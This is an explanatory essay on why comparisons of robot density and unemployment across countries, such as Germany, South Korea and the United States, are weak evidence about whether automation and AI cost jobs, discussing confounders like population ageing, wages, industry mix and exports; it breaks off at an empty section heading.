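# Why cross-country correlations mislead forecasts of AI job losses

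## What do comparisons of automation and employment measure?

Economists who study automation and jobs compare places, firms or occupations that automated a lot with others that automated little. The simplest comparison is between whole countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) report in *Demographics and Automation* that in 2014 South Korea had 19.7 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1 and Japan 13.8, while the United States had 8.4. None of the first three countries had mass unemployment, which is puzzling if robots take jobs.

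Many people infer from this that automation does not cause job losses. The newsletter article *Robots don't want human jobs*, for example, cited low unemployment in rich countries, including Japan and South Korea, in response to the fear that employers would replace their staff with machines. Some people now extend the inference to artificial intelligence (AI). Whether it is sound depends partly on what the robot and unemployment figures count.

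### Counting robots

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. The International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade body, compiles an international count of industrial robots. It defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable, and multipurpose" machine. Such robots weld, paint, assemble and package goods without a human operator. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) explain in *Robots and Jobs* that the definition excludes textile looms, cranes, lifts and conveyor belts, because they serve a single purpose or need an operator. A factory that uses many single-purpose machines can therefore be highly automated but have no industrial robots.

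Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. Some researchers instead count robots per thousand workers, or per thousand industrial workers, which includes those in mining, construction and utilities, so figures from different studies are often not comparable. The worker count affects density as much as the robot count does. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global robot density in factories doubled in seven years* ranked China third in the world in 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. A year later, the federation's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* used updated Chinese labour statistics and ranked China 22nd in 2024, with 166. Since the federation described 166 as a 17% rise from 2023, the revised 2023 figure must be about 142, less than a third of the original.

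Robot density also rises when manufacturers cut jobs without installing any robots. A country with 3,000 robots and 100,000 manufacturing workers has a density of 300 robots per 10,000 workers. If 20,000 of those workers lose their jobs for any reason, the density rises to 375.

AI software has no stock of machines to count, so researchers rely on surveys of who uses it or on exposure scores. An exposure score rates how much of the work in an occupation, industry, area or country a technology could do or is doing.

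### Employment and unemployment

The unemployment rate and the employment rate have different denominators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) counts people in the United States as employed if they did any paid work in the survey week. It counts them as unemployed only if they had no work, were available for it, and had either actively looked for it in the previous four weeks or were on temporary layoff. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed. The employment rate is the share of the population of a given age that has a job. In October 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.1% and the employment rate for people aged 16 and over was 59.3%. Another 6.0 million people wanted a job but were not counted among the 7.1 million unemployed because they had not looked recently or could not start.

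Job losses can therefore leave the unemployment rate unchanged. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 have jobs and 25 are looking for one. The labour force is 625 and the unemployment rate is 4%. A factory then automates, and 24 of its workers lose their jobs and retire early. One of the 25 job seekers also stops looking. The town now has 576 people in work and 24 unemployed, so the unemployment rate is still 4%, but the employment rate has fallen from 60% to 57.6%. If the 25 people who left the labour force had looked for work instead, the unemployment rate would have risen to 7.8%.

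Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. In *Robots and Non-Participation*, Di Giacomo and Lerch estimate that each additional industrial robot displaced four workers from the labour force between 1993 and 2014, and that people in heavily automated regions left through early retirement or disability insurance. The employment rate falls when people leave the labour force, but it also falls when a population ages. Economists often deal with ageing by looking only at people aged 25 to 54, which excludes anyone who retires early at 58.

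The same arithmetic may mean very little over a single month. According to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), US employers cut 6,000 jobs that month while unemployment fell to 4%, because the labour force shrank by 178,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, said unemployment fell for the wrong reason. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thought the labour force was probably not shrinking, and noted that the employment rate of prime-age workers had stayed at 80.7%. Berger had good reason to be cautious. The job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics regards a monthly change in employment as statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000 in the employer survey or 650,000 in the household survey.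 Nothing in the November figures points to automation as the cause.

### How automation changes the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by a worker or a machine. In a car plant, the tasks might include welding a door frame, fitting a seat and checking the paint. Advances in automation let machines do more of the tasks. Firms automate those tasks only where the machine is cheaper than the worker, so a robot that pays for itself in a high-wage country may not be worth buying in a low-wage one.

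The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over workers' tasks. Suppose machines do 20 of an industry's 100 tasks and then take over 4 more. Workers now do 76 tasks instead of 80, and in the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs*, the industry needs 5% fewer workers if nothing else changes.

Automation also lowers costs, which usually raises output and, with it, demand for labour. This rise in demand is called the productivity effect. Cheaper cars leave buyers with money to spend on more cars or on restaurant meals, and both require workers for the tasks that machines cannot do. The size of the effect depends on how strongly buyers respond. A firm that needs half as many hours per car keeps its workforce only if it sells twice as many cars. The effect also depends on how much the machine saves. A robot that is 2% cheaper than a worker displaces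 that worker just as a robot that is 50% cheaper does, but it leaves almost nothing to pass on in lower prices. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the productivity effect is proportional to this saving, so the machines that save the least can reduce employment the most.

New tasks also add to the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect because it brings labour back into production. Robots create some of this work, since about two-thirds of their cost goes to specialised firms that install, program and maintain them. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, examine how the same forces apply to AI. They know of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations. A forecaster can therefore list the jobs at risk much more easily than the jobs to come.

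An accounting identity ties these effects together:

total pay of labour = labour's share of output × output

Workers' total pay equals their share of output, or WL = sY, where W is the average wage, L the number of workers, s labour's share and Y the value of output. Displacement lowers s, new tasks raise it, and the productivity effect raises Y. Suppose output is 1,000 and workers receive 60% of it, or 600. If automation cuts their share to 57%, their total pay falls to about 581 when output grows by 2%, but rises to 627 when output grows by 10%. Output must grow by about 5.3% to keep their total pay at 600.

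The identity gives total pay, but the number of jobs also depends on wages. In the second case total pay rises by 4.5%, so if the average wage rises by 6%, employment falls by about 1.4%. The identity holds by definition, so a fall in labour's share does not prove that machines caused it. Researchers need further evidence to separate the effects. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, a weaker reinstatement effect and slower productivity growth.

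### Correlation and cause

Robot density and the employment rate would be positively correlated across countries if countries with more robots tended to have a larger share of their people in work. This correlation can arise even if robots have no effect on jobs.

A confounder is something that affects both automation and employment and so creates a correlation between them. Ageing, for example, encourages manufacturers to buy robots by leaving them short of the middle-aged workers who do most manual production work. Ageing also changes how many people hold or want a job. A confounder can instead hide a real effect if it raises employment in the places where robots lower it.

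Reverse causation occurs when labour market conditions drive automation. For example, a manufacturer buys robots because low unemployment has left it unable to fill its vacancies.

An instrument, a variable that affects employment only through its effect on automation, can avoid both problems. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* uses the spread of robots through European industries as an instrument for their spread in the United States. An increase in robots in European car plants reflects advances in what robots can do, and has no obvious connection with a labour dispute in Michigan. The method fails if the instrument is linked to employment in some other way. For example, Chinese imports might have hit the same industry on both continents, leading European firms to automate and American firms to cut jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo test for this.

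Instruments can also help explain what causes automation. When Acemoglu and Restrepo studied whether ageing leads to more robots, they used past birth rates as the instrument for ageing. Migrants may move in response to new technology and so change a country's age structure, but today's robots cannot alter how many children were born decades ago.

### Relative and aggregate effects

Even without confounders, a comparison of more and less automated places, firms or occupations measures a relative effect, which is the difference between them. A forecaster may want the aggregate effect, which is the change in a whole economy compared with what would have happened without the technology.

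Suppose two towns of equal size both have an employment rate of 60%. The first installs robots, and its rate falls to 58%. The robots make the first town's products cheaper, so people in the second town have more to spend, and the rate there rises to 61%. The relative effect is a loss of 3 percentage points, the gap between the two towns. The aggregate effect is a loss of half a point, because the average across both towns falls from 60% to 59.5%. The second town's gain is a spillover, an effect of one unit's automation on other units.

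Spillovers can also give the relative effect the opposite sign from the aggregate effect. For example, a firm automates, cuts its prices and hires 10 people, while a rival of the same size loses orders and lays off 15. The automating firm has gained 25 jobs relative to its rival, but the two firms together have lost 5. Comparisons also miss effects that all units share. If AI lowered the employment rate by two percentage points in every town, the relative effect would be zero. To estimate an aggregate effect from a relative one, researchers have to add assumptions about how the units affect one another, such as a model of trade between local areas.

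### Levels of comparison

Researchers compare automation and employment at five main levels, and ask a different question at each.

- Countries: do economies with more automation employ a larger or smaller share of their people? National totals already contain the spillovers between a country's own firms and regions, so this level is the nearest to an aggregate effect. It is also the one where the units are fewest and differ in the most ways.
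- Country-industry pairs, such as German car making or Korean electronics: do industries that automate faster gain or lose work, compared with other industries in the same country and with the same industry abroad? Researchers can set aside whatever affects a whole country equally. They do not see the jobs that displaced workers find in other industries.
- Local areas: does employment change differently where the local industries automated? US studies often use commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Researchers usually lack a count of robots for each zone, so they use a shift-share design, which predicts each area's exposure from its earlier industry mix and industry-wide changes in technology. If a fifth of an area's workers made cars, and car makers nationally added 5 robots per thousand workers, the car industry contributes 1 robot per thousand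 to that area's score. The employment figures include laid-off workers who found other work nearby.
- Firms: does a firm that automates employ more or fewer people afterwards than a similar firm that does not? Losses at rivals are outside the answer, or distort it if the rivals serve as the comparison group.
- Occupations: do jobs whose tasks a technology can do shrink relative to other jobs? Most AI studies at this level start from exposure scores. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the prevailing scores measure whether automation is technically feasible, and leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that decide whether and how fast employers adopt it.

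Researchers have also run randomised trials of AI, in which they give a tool to some workers but not others. Most of these trials measure how much faster or better a person completes a task. The number of people the employer then needs depends on how much more it can sell.

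## How have country comparisons been used in the argument about jobs?

Writers have used national figures to argue both that machines eliminate jobs and that they do not. Some compare several countries over the same years, and others compare one country with its own past. Most of the figures are accurate, but the arguments are usually weakest in what they assume about how many people would have had jobs with fewer machines. Few writers state this assumption.

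### The Brookings article

*Don't blame the robots for lost manufacturing jobs*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives one detailed version of the argument. It begins by noting that between 1993 and 2007 the number of industrial robots per hour worked in the United States rose by 237%, while the country lost 2.2 million manufacturing jobs. Brookings pointed out that this correlation doesn't show that robots caused the losses, which offshoring or a shortage of skills might explain instead.

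It then compared countries to test whether robots replace workers. If they do, the countries with the most robots should have lost the most manufacturing jobs. The robot figures, from a study by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, covered 1993 to 2007, and the job figures covered 1996 to 2012. Brookings started the job figures three years later to give robots time to affect employment and ended them with the latest data it had, so they include the 2008–2009 recession.

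Germany used over three times as many robots per hour worked as the United States, largely because of its car industry, yet it lost 19% of its manufacturing jobs while the United States lost 33%. South Korea, France and Italy also added more robots than the United States and lost fewer jobs, while the United Kingdom and Australia invested less in robots and lost jobs faster. Brookings concluded that there was "essentially no relationship" between robot use and the change in manufacturing employment.

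Brookings also calculated how many jobs each country would have lost if losses had been proportional to the increase in robots. The United States would have lost a third more jobs than it did, and Germany 50% more, while the United Kingdom lost five times more than predicted. As shares of manufacturing employment, the predicted losses are about 44% for the United States (33% × 4/3) and 28.5% for Germany (19% × 1.5). The United States has the larger predicted loss despite having far fewer robots, so the calculation presumably uses the percentage growth in robots. By that measure, the country where robot use grew faster also lost the larger share of its factory jobs. The contrast between Germany and the United States therefore depends on using the number of robots rather than their growth, and Brookings did not explain why the number is the better measure.

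Having found no relationship, Brookings wrote that robots "cannot be said to have caused job losses" in the period, which is a cautious reading of the data. It then made the stronger claim that it is "factually wrong" to suggest that robots were a causal factor in the decline of US manufacturing employment. That would follow only if Germany and the United States would have lost similar shares of their factory jobs without robots. If Germany would have lost only 5% without them, for example, robots would account for most of its 19% loss, even though it still did better than the United States.

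GE reprinted the article, and the German example spread. McMullan (2017), in *It's Not Automation, It's the Trade Deficit*, noted that Peter Navarro, then a trade adviser to President Trump, was also using it. In McMullan's account, which did not mention the 19% loss, Germany had recently added many robots without its manufacturing workforce shrinking.

The result also varies with the years and countries chosen. *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (Houseman, 2018) cites a US International Trade Commission analysis in which German manufacturing employment fell by almost 9% between 1998 and 2014. Japan, which also has many robots, lost about as large a share of its manufacturing jobs as the United States did. But Japan's working-age population shrank by over 9% in those years, while the American one grew by more than 16%.

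### Low unemployment in highly automated countries

The robot industry has used similar comparisons for years. In 2018 the International Federation of Robotics noted that Germany had 309 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees and 44 million people in work, the most since reunification, and concluded that robots had not "made a dent" in employment. But the employment figure covers the whole economy, so it can reach a record even while factories cut jobs, if other industries hire enough people.

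The International Federation of Robotics' *The Impact of Robots* (2026) argues that automation allows major economies to keep employment high. As evidence, it notes that South Korea, Germany and Japan have some of the world's lowest unemployment rates. By the federation's count, South Korea had 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, Germany had 449 and Japan had 446. The comparison supports the claim only if unemployment in these countries would have been higher without robots. Yet the federation lists ageing populations and labour shortages among the main reasons why companies buy robots, and a labour shortage keeps unemployment low whether or not anyone automates. The federation also cites studies of individual plants and acknowledges that findings for the United States are mixed, but it sees no reason to expect AI to change automation's effect on employment significantly.

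The subtitle of *Robots don't want human jobs* is "Countries with high automation have more jobs." Much of the research the newsletter summarised looked within single countries, for example at Finnish companies and Japanese regions. The newsletter's only comparison of countries was a remark about low unemployment in Japan and South Korea.

### One country before and after

Other writers compare a country with its own past. *How many jobs will AI eliminate?* (Candelon, Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin, 2025) compares the United States in 2024 with the United States in 1964. Over that period, output per hour roughly tripled and the number of jobs grew to 2.7 times its 1964 level. Unemployment fell from 5.2% to 4%, and the share of adults in the labour force rose from 58.7% to 62.6%. These rates imply that the share of adults with jobs rose from about 55.6% to 60.1%.

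This is better evidence than the unemployment rate alone. It shows that sixty years of automation, combined with everything else that happened, did not leave a smaller share of Americans in work. Crediting technology with that outcome assumes that nothing else raised employment, but millions of women took paid jobs in those decades. Candelon and his co-authors thought future mass job losses unlikely, but allowed that AI "may be an entirely different ballgame".

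Atkinson (2023), president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was more confident. He told a US Senate forum on AI that fears of mass job losses were unwarranted, because unemployment was no higher than in 1900 although American productivity had risen about sevenfold since then. He added that employment had grown at the same rate as the labour force since 1850, which is another way of saying that the unemployment rate did not change. He also said that outside recessions the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ensures full employment even if AI is automating tasks. If he is right, a steady unemployment rate partly reflects the central bank's success and is a poor guide to how many workers machines displaced.

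Job totals can mislead as well. In an article on what the Industrial Revolution suggests about AI, The Economist observed that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860. Population growth can produce much of such a rise whatever happens to technology.

The argument from history long predates current AI systems. The World Economic Forum's *Why US workers shouldn't fear a robot taking their job* (2016) relied on a US unemployment rate of 4.9% after decades of robots and computers. A commentary in The Washington Times (January 2026) declared forecasts of mass unemployment from AI "refuted by history", including a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. A past employment rate can refute such a forecast only if AI will leave people as much other work to move into as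 earlier machines did, which is what the two sides dispute.

### Falling factory employment as proof of job losses

The opposite inference starts from the coincidence that Brookings rejected: American factories acquired more robots and employed fewer people. In *Mexico taking U.S. factory jobs?*, Wiseman (2016) reported for the Associated Press that the United States had lost more than 7 million factory jobs since 1979 while factory output had more than doubled. He cited a Ball State University study that attributed 13% of lost factory jobs to trade and 88% to "robots and other homegrown factors".

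The second half of that phrase soon disappeared. Andrew Yang, then seeking the Democratic nomination for president, wrote in *Yes, robots are stealing your jobs* (2019) that automation had caused 88% of the factory job losses from 2000 to 2010. *Automation Is Not What's Hurting Workers* (Cass, 2019) quotes his claim that "we automated away four million manufacturing jobs" in a group of Midwestern and neighbouring states, and his prediction that truck drivers and call centre workers would be next. NBC News (2019) found that the figure was far from the number of manufacturing jobs those states had lost. Pete Buttigieg, another candidate, said automation had eliminated six jobs for every one lost to trade.

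Ball State itself described the category more broadly. In IndustryWeek's *Robot Arms Replace Factory Hands*, the university's Michael Hicks attributed 95% of the losses since the late 1970s to "productivity improvements including automation and computer technology". Such estimates divide the change in employment into a part that matches the change in output and a part that matches the change in output per worker. Anyone who calls the second part automation assumes that only machines raise output per worker.

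Suppose a country has two factories with 50 workers each. One makes 70 units and the other makes 30. Imports force the less productive factory to close, so 50 workers now make 70 units. At the old average of one unit per worker, 70 units would have taken 70 workers. The calculation therefore attributes 30 lost jobs to lower output and 20 to higher productivity, even though imports caused all 50 losses and neither factory installed new machines.

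Houseman points out that labour productivity reflects many things besides automation. She also shows that the apparently strong growth in factory output came largely from the computer and electronics industry, because statisticians count a faster computer as more output. McMullan summarises a study by Adams Nager of ITIF, which found that US computer output rose by 179% in official figures between 2000 and 2010, even though companies made fewer computers. Without the computer industry, manufacturing output grew less than half as fast as private-sector output from 1979 to 2000.

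The timing of manufacturing job losses also fits poorly with automation as an explanation. Nager found that manufacturing productivity rose by 25.8% relative to the rest of the economy in the 1990s and by 22.7% in the 2000s, yet job losses were ten times greater in the second decade. CEPR, a Washington think tank, also pointed to the steep fall in jobs between 2000 and 2007 when it criticised an Associated Press fact check that had corrected Senator Elizabeth Warren for blaming trade. The fact check had argued that economists mostly blame automation. Houseman's review of the research up to 2018 found that trade contributed significantly to the collapse of the 2000s, and found little support for automation as its cause. Robots may still have eliminated some jobs, but the national totals cannot show how many.

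People draw the same inference from single factories. In 2026, union officials linked more than 1,000 layoffs at a General Motors electric vehicle plant to the arrival of 50 robots. ITIF's *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers* (2026) replied that the company had cut production because of weak demand, and that the robots reportedly did only one task, bolting on body panels. Weak demand more plausibly explains most of the layoffs, though the robots may have replaced a few workers.

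### France and the United States in 2026

In August 2026 the investment firm Apollo (2026) published a note by its chief economist, Torsten Slok, on the widening gap between French and American unemployment. Slok wrote that Europe and the United States "face the same AI displacement", but that only the United States gets the new companies, investment and hiring that come from building the technology. He thought the gap was starting to look like a result of this difference.

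In *America gets the AI boom. Europe gets the layoffs*, published in The Spectator, Lynn compared the United States with Europe. French unemployment had reached 8.3% in the second quarter of 2026, against 4.1% in the United States. American AI companies were on track to spend between $660 billion and $725 billion on infrastructure that year, while Lynn put AI investment in the European Union at $46 billion. He stated the assumption the argument needs, that organisations adopt AI at roughly the same rate everywhere.

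Survey figures contradict it. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Can Europe's social model survive AI?*, 43% of American workers used AI in early 2026, compared with 28.1% in France. If greater AI use led to greater job losses, the United States should have had more of them than France. Slok and Lynn could answer that the American investment boom made up for the difference, but they would need separate estimates of the jobs lost and the jobs gained. Without those, the theory fits any pair of unemployment rates, because they could attribute any difference to the strength of the boom.

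Europe has also had higher unemployment than the United States for years. In 2016 the commentary that the World Economic Forum published put the US rate at less than half the European Union's and blamed European labour laws. Long-standing laws cannot easily explain why the gap with France has recently widened. Lynn mentions that immigration to the United States had fallen sharply and that people were leaving the labour force. These changes might help explain the wider gap, because both can hold unemployment down without creating jobs.

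Twelve days after the note on France, Slok (2026) took unemployment in India and the Philippines as a sign that AI was not causing job losses in the most exposed economies. The rate was near 6% in India and near 5% in the Philippines, where many people work in call centres and back offices, and both rates were well below those of 2021, a pandemic year. But both countries mostly use AI that others build, which was the reason he had given for rising unemployment in France. Dan O'Brien, writing in The Currency, used unemployment in the European Union to argue that fears about AI and jobs were greatly exaggerated for the moment.

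In September, Slok (2026) wrote in *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* that there was still no evidence of AI replacing workers, which is hard to reconcile with his reference to "the same AI displacement" a few weeks earlier. This time he cited a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Among firms using AI, 4% of service firms and no manufacturers reported layoffs, while 34% of service firms and 22% of manufacturers were retraining staff. The survey asked employers directly, so it avoids the problems of comparing countries, but its layoff figures would miss firms that hired fewer people because of AI.

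## Why can automation cost jobs while highly automated countries have high employment?

Robots can lower employment in every country that installs them, yet the countries with the most robots can still have the largest share of their people in work. This happens if manufacturers buy most of their robots where workers are already scarce, or if whatever leads them to buy robots also raises employment. Comparisons between countries then mix the effect of robots on jobs with the reasons firms bought them. Economists have studied one of these reasons, population ageing, in some detail.

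### Ageing and the demand for robots

Ageing leaves factories short of manual workers, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Demographics and Automation*. In US census data, the ratio of blue-collar workers to office and service workers falls sharply from about age 50 or 55. When manual workers are scarce, factories have to pay them more, so machines that used to cost more than a worker become worth buying.

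They tested this on 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. The measure includes forecasts because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a manufacturer buying one in the 2010s had to think about the workforce of the 2020s. The number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the half of the countries that aged faster, and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half.

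Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. In countries where the ratio of older to middle-aged workers rose by 10 percentage points more, firms added about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers. The average increase was about 3. The ratio was set to rise by 51 points in Germany and 28 in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been half as large.

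When Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates between 1950 and 1984 as the instrument for ageing, so that migration could not distort the result, the estimated effect of ageing on robot adoption became slightly larger. Ageing before 1990 did not predict robot adoption after 1993, so a long-standing difference between old and young countries is a less likely explanation. Ageing countries also did not import more computers or vending machines, which they might have done if they were buying more technology of every kind.

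The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. NBER, the US research organisation that published an earlier draft, summarised that draft in *Automation Can Be a Response to an Aging Workforce* (2018). The summary gave 0.9 robots instead of 1.6 and attributed a quarter of the gap between Germany and the United States to ageing. In the final version, one estimate that gives more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors attributes about 80% of the gap to ageing.

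Researchers also disagree somewhat about which part of demographic change matters. Abeliansky and Prettner (2021), in *Population Growth and Automation Density*, found that 1% higher population growth went with about 2% lower growth in robot density, also in a sample of 60 countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no relationship between population growth and robots once they accounted for the age of the workforce. In both accounts, a shortage of workers leads to automation.

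In an MIT News article about the research, Acemoglu called this "a potential explanation" for why workers in South Korea, Japan and Germany have fared better than those in the United States. Robots more often filled in for missing workers in Germany and displaced existing workers in the United States. In the US data, job losses from robots were concentrated among people aged 35 to 54, who belong to the age group that ageing countries are short of.

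In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the effects of automation on wages and employment also depend on why firms automate. In an ageing country, firms automate because the wages of production workers have risen. The robots may reverse part of that rise, but they cannot push wages below their original level, because firms would not have added the robots at those wages. In a country that adopts robots because foreign manufacturers have improved them, wages have not risen first, so wages and employment can fall.

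Acemoglu's explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it directly. It examines why countries adopt robots and does not estimate how the robots affected employment in Germany or South Korea. Its main comparison also leaves out Japan, whose robot counts are not comparable over time.

### Farm workers and immigrants

Populations age slowly, and many other things change at the same time, so a sudden change in the supply of workers gives better evidence that scarcity leads to automation. The United States created such a change on 31 December 1964, when it ended the bracero agreements, under which American farms had hired Mexican workers for a season at a time. At the programme's height, farms hired almost half a million of these workers a year. The government hoped that ending the agreements would raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

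*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) used archival records to measure each state's dependence on braceros. In the six most dependent states, which included California and Texas, braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farm workers. After the braceros left, farm wages there rose no faster than in states that had employed few or none, and farms did not hire measurably more American workers.

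Many growers bought machines instead. A tomato harvester that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers had used it. California's growers, who had relied on braceros, adopted it rapidly as soon as the programme ended. Adoption did not rise comparably in Ohio, where the end of the programme had almost no effect on the supply of workers. Growers in the affected states also mechanised cotton and sugar beet production faster. Production fell for asparagus, lettuce and celery, which no machine could yet harvest.

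The tomato harvester was already on sale before 1964, so the sudden demand for it afterwards came from the loss of workers. A comparison of the two states in the late 1960s would have shown many more harvesters in California and no sign that American farm workers there had suffered. Yet the harvester did replace labour. It did the work of people who had gone home, and it could have displaced workers in a state where growers still had all of theirs.

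Lewis (2011), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, examined the opposite case, in which workers became more plentiful. In American cities where immigration increased the supply of less-skilled workers faster during the 1980s and 1990s, metalworking and equipment plants adopted significantly less automation machinery per unit of output. These plants had started with plans similar to those of plants elsewhere, which makes it less likely that immigrants simply settled where manufacturers had little interest in machines. In an earlier working paper, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, Lewis found the same pattern among plants in the same narrow industry.

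### How ageing could hide job losses

Even a small effect of ageing on employment can hide the effect of robots. The following calculation illustrates this but is not an estimate.

Suppose that each additional robot per thousand industrial workers lowers the employment rate by 0.05 percentage points. This figure comes from a US estimate, based on local labour markets, that each additional robot per thousand workers of all kinds lowers the rate by 0.2 points. If industry provides a quarter of all jobs, one robot per thousand industrial workers equals a quarter of a robot per thousand workers overall, so the effect is a quarter of 0.2 points, or 0.05.

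Suppose also that each percentage point of ageing raises the employment rate by k points, perhaps because employers who are short of staff hire people they would otherwise have turned away. A researcher compares robots with employment across countries and leaves out ageing. The result then includes part of the effect of ageing, which can be worked out in three steps:

1. Ten points of ageing lead to 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, so one point leads to 0.16. Where ageing is the reason for an additional robot, that robot therefore comes with 1/0.16, or 6.25, points of ageing.
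2. Ageing accounts for only 35% of the variation in robots. On average, then, an additional robot comes with 0.35 × 6.25, or about 2.2, points of ageing.
3. Each of those points raises the employment rate by k, so the researcher adds 2.2k to the true effect of the robot.

measured effect = −0.05 + k × 0.35/0.16 ≈ −0.05 + 2.2k

The measured effect is zero when k is about 0.023. At that value, 10 points of ageing raise the employment rate by less than a quarter of a point, and the full difference in ageing between Germany and the United States raises it by about half a point. Few people would notice an effect that small, but it would completely hide the job losses. If k were 0.05, the researcher would find that each robot raised the employment rate by about 0.06 points.

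The numbers are approximate. The 35% comes from a comparison with ageing alone, while the 1.6 robots come from models that also account for income, education and other factors. The calculation assumes that the other causes of robot adoption do not affect employment.

k can also be negative, and probably is if the employment rate covers everyone aged 16 and over, including the retired. If k were −0.023, the measured effect would be −0.10, and robots would look twice as harmful as they are. Retirement matters much less among people aged 25 to 54, so a shortage of workers is more likely to make k positive for that group. The same robots could therefore appear harmless or very harmful depending on which employment rate the researcher chose.

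### Wages

High wages encourage automation even in countries that are not ageing. ITIF's *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* estimated how long a $250,000 robot system takes to pay for itself if it runs two shifts a day and replaces two operators on each. In South Korea, where a manufacturing worker cost $45,960 a year, it would take 15 months. If workers cost a tenth as much, it would take roughly 150 months, longer than the average robot lasts. In 2017 Germany had 322 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and India had 3.

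Countries with high wages usually have better schools, roads and courts, which can affect how many people have jobs. High employment can also cause automation. When few people are looking for work, employers have to pay more to attract them, which makes robots a better investment.

Rich countries do not necessarily have higher employment rates than poor ones. In many poor countries, people cannot afford to be out of work, so a large share have some kind of job. Comparing rich and poor countries could therefore make robots look more harmful than they are, while comparing only rich countries could make them look less harmful.

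Wages leave much of the variation in robot use unexplained. ITIF calculated that South Korea had 239% more robots than its wages would predict, while Germany had 18% fewer and the United States 49% fewer. ITIF suggested that government policy might be one reason. For example, South Korea gives a tax credit for new equipment, and Singapore lets firms deduct the full cost of a robot in the first year. Governments that help manufacturers buy robots may also help them in other ways that protect jobs, and in a comparison of countries, the robots would appear to have protected those jobs.

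### Industry mix

Car makers use far more robots than most other manufacturers. According to ITIF, they account for 30% to 60% of robot adoption, depending on the country. In *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, Demaitre (2026) attributes South Korea's world-leading robot density to its large electronics and car industries.

A country can therefore have a high robot density without automating any particular job more than other countries do. Suppose that car makers everywhere have 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers and all other manufacturers have 100. A country where car makers employ 15% of manufacturing workers then has a robot density of 235, compared with 145 where they employ 5%. The first country looks 62% more automated, although its car makers and its other manufacturers use no more robots per worker than those in the second.

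If the world then buys more cars, employment rises in the country with the large car industry. The data will show high robot density together with growing employment, even though the robots did not cause the growth. If car sales collapse, the data will make robots look harmful.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that firms in faster-ageing countries installed more robots even within the same industry, so industry mix does not explain the link between ageing and robots. Industry mix also explains only part of the ranking of countries. ITIF pointed out that France, Canada and Brazil have fairly large car industries but fewer robots than their wages would predict.

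### Exports

When robots make a country's products cheaper, some of the resulting job losses may occur abroad. Suppose two countries each employ 100 people to make 100 cars. Manufacturers in one country install robots that halve the labour needed per car. They cut their prices and sell 180 cars, which takes 90 workers. Manufacturers in the other country now sell only 60 cars, which takes 60 workers. The country with robots has lost 10% of its car jobs and the country without them 40%, so robots appear to protect jobs. But the two countries together now employ 150 car workers instead of 200.

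ITIF took a similar pattern as evidence in favour of robots. It noted that countries with more robots tend to have higher manufacturing output, that robots help them gain global market share, and that Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom had few robots and lost the most manufacturing jobs. This may be a good reason for an individual country to automate, but it is poor evidence about the effect on employment worldwide, because one country's gain in market share is another's loss. The Brookings article's comparison of Germany and the United States has the same weakness.

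The example leaves out the jobs that cheaper cars create in other industries, so total employment might fall by fewer than 50 jobs or not at all. Comparing the two countries cannot show which happens, because cheaper cars affect both.

Robot production also skews comparisons between countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that Germany and Japan produced and exported more than 80% of the 381,000 robots installed worldwide in 2017. Many of the people who design and build robots therefore work in two of the most automated countries, but the robots may displace workers anywhere.

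### Labour market institutions

Acemoglu and Restrepo found more robot adoption in countries with more union bargaining, stronger employment protection and higher taxes on labour. They suggest that these institutions raise the cost of labour and so encourage firms to automate.

The same institutions also affect employment directly, though not all in the same direction. Employment protection makes layoffs harder but also makes employers more cautious about hiring. Taxes on labour probably reduce employment. Where they also encourage automation, they make robots look more harmful than they are.

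Institutions may also change how robots affect employment. A car maker that cannot easily dismiss its welders may install welding robots and train the welders for other work, while a competitor in another country lays its welders off. If so, robots have no single effect on employment that a comparison of countries could estimate, and Germany's experience is a poor guide to what would happen in the United States.

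### Errors in robot density

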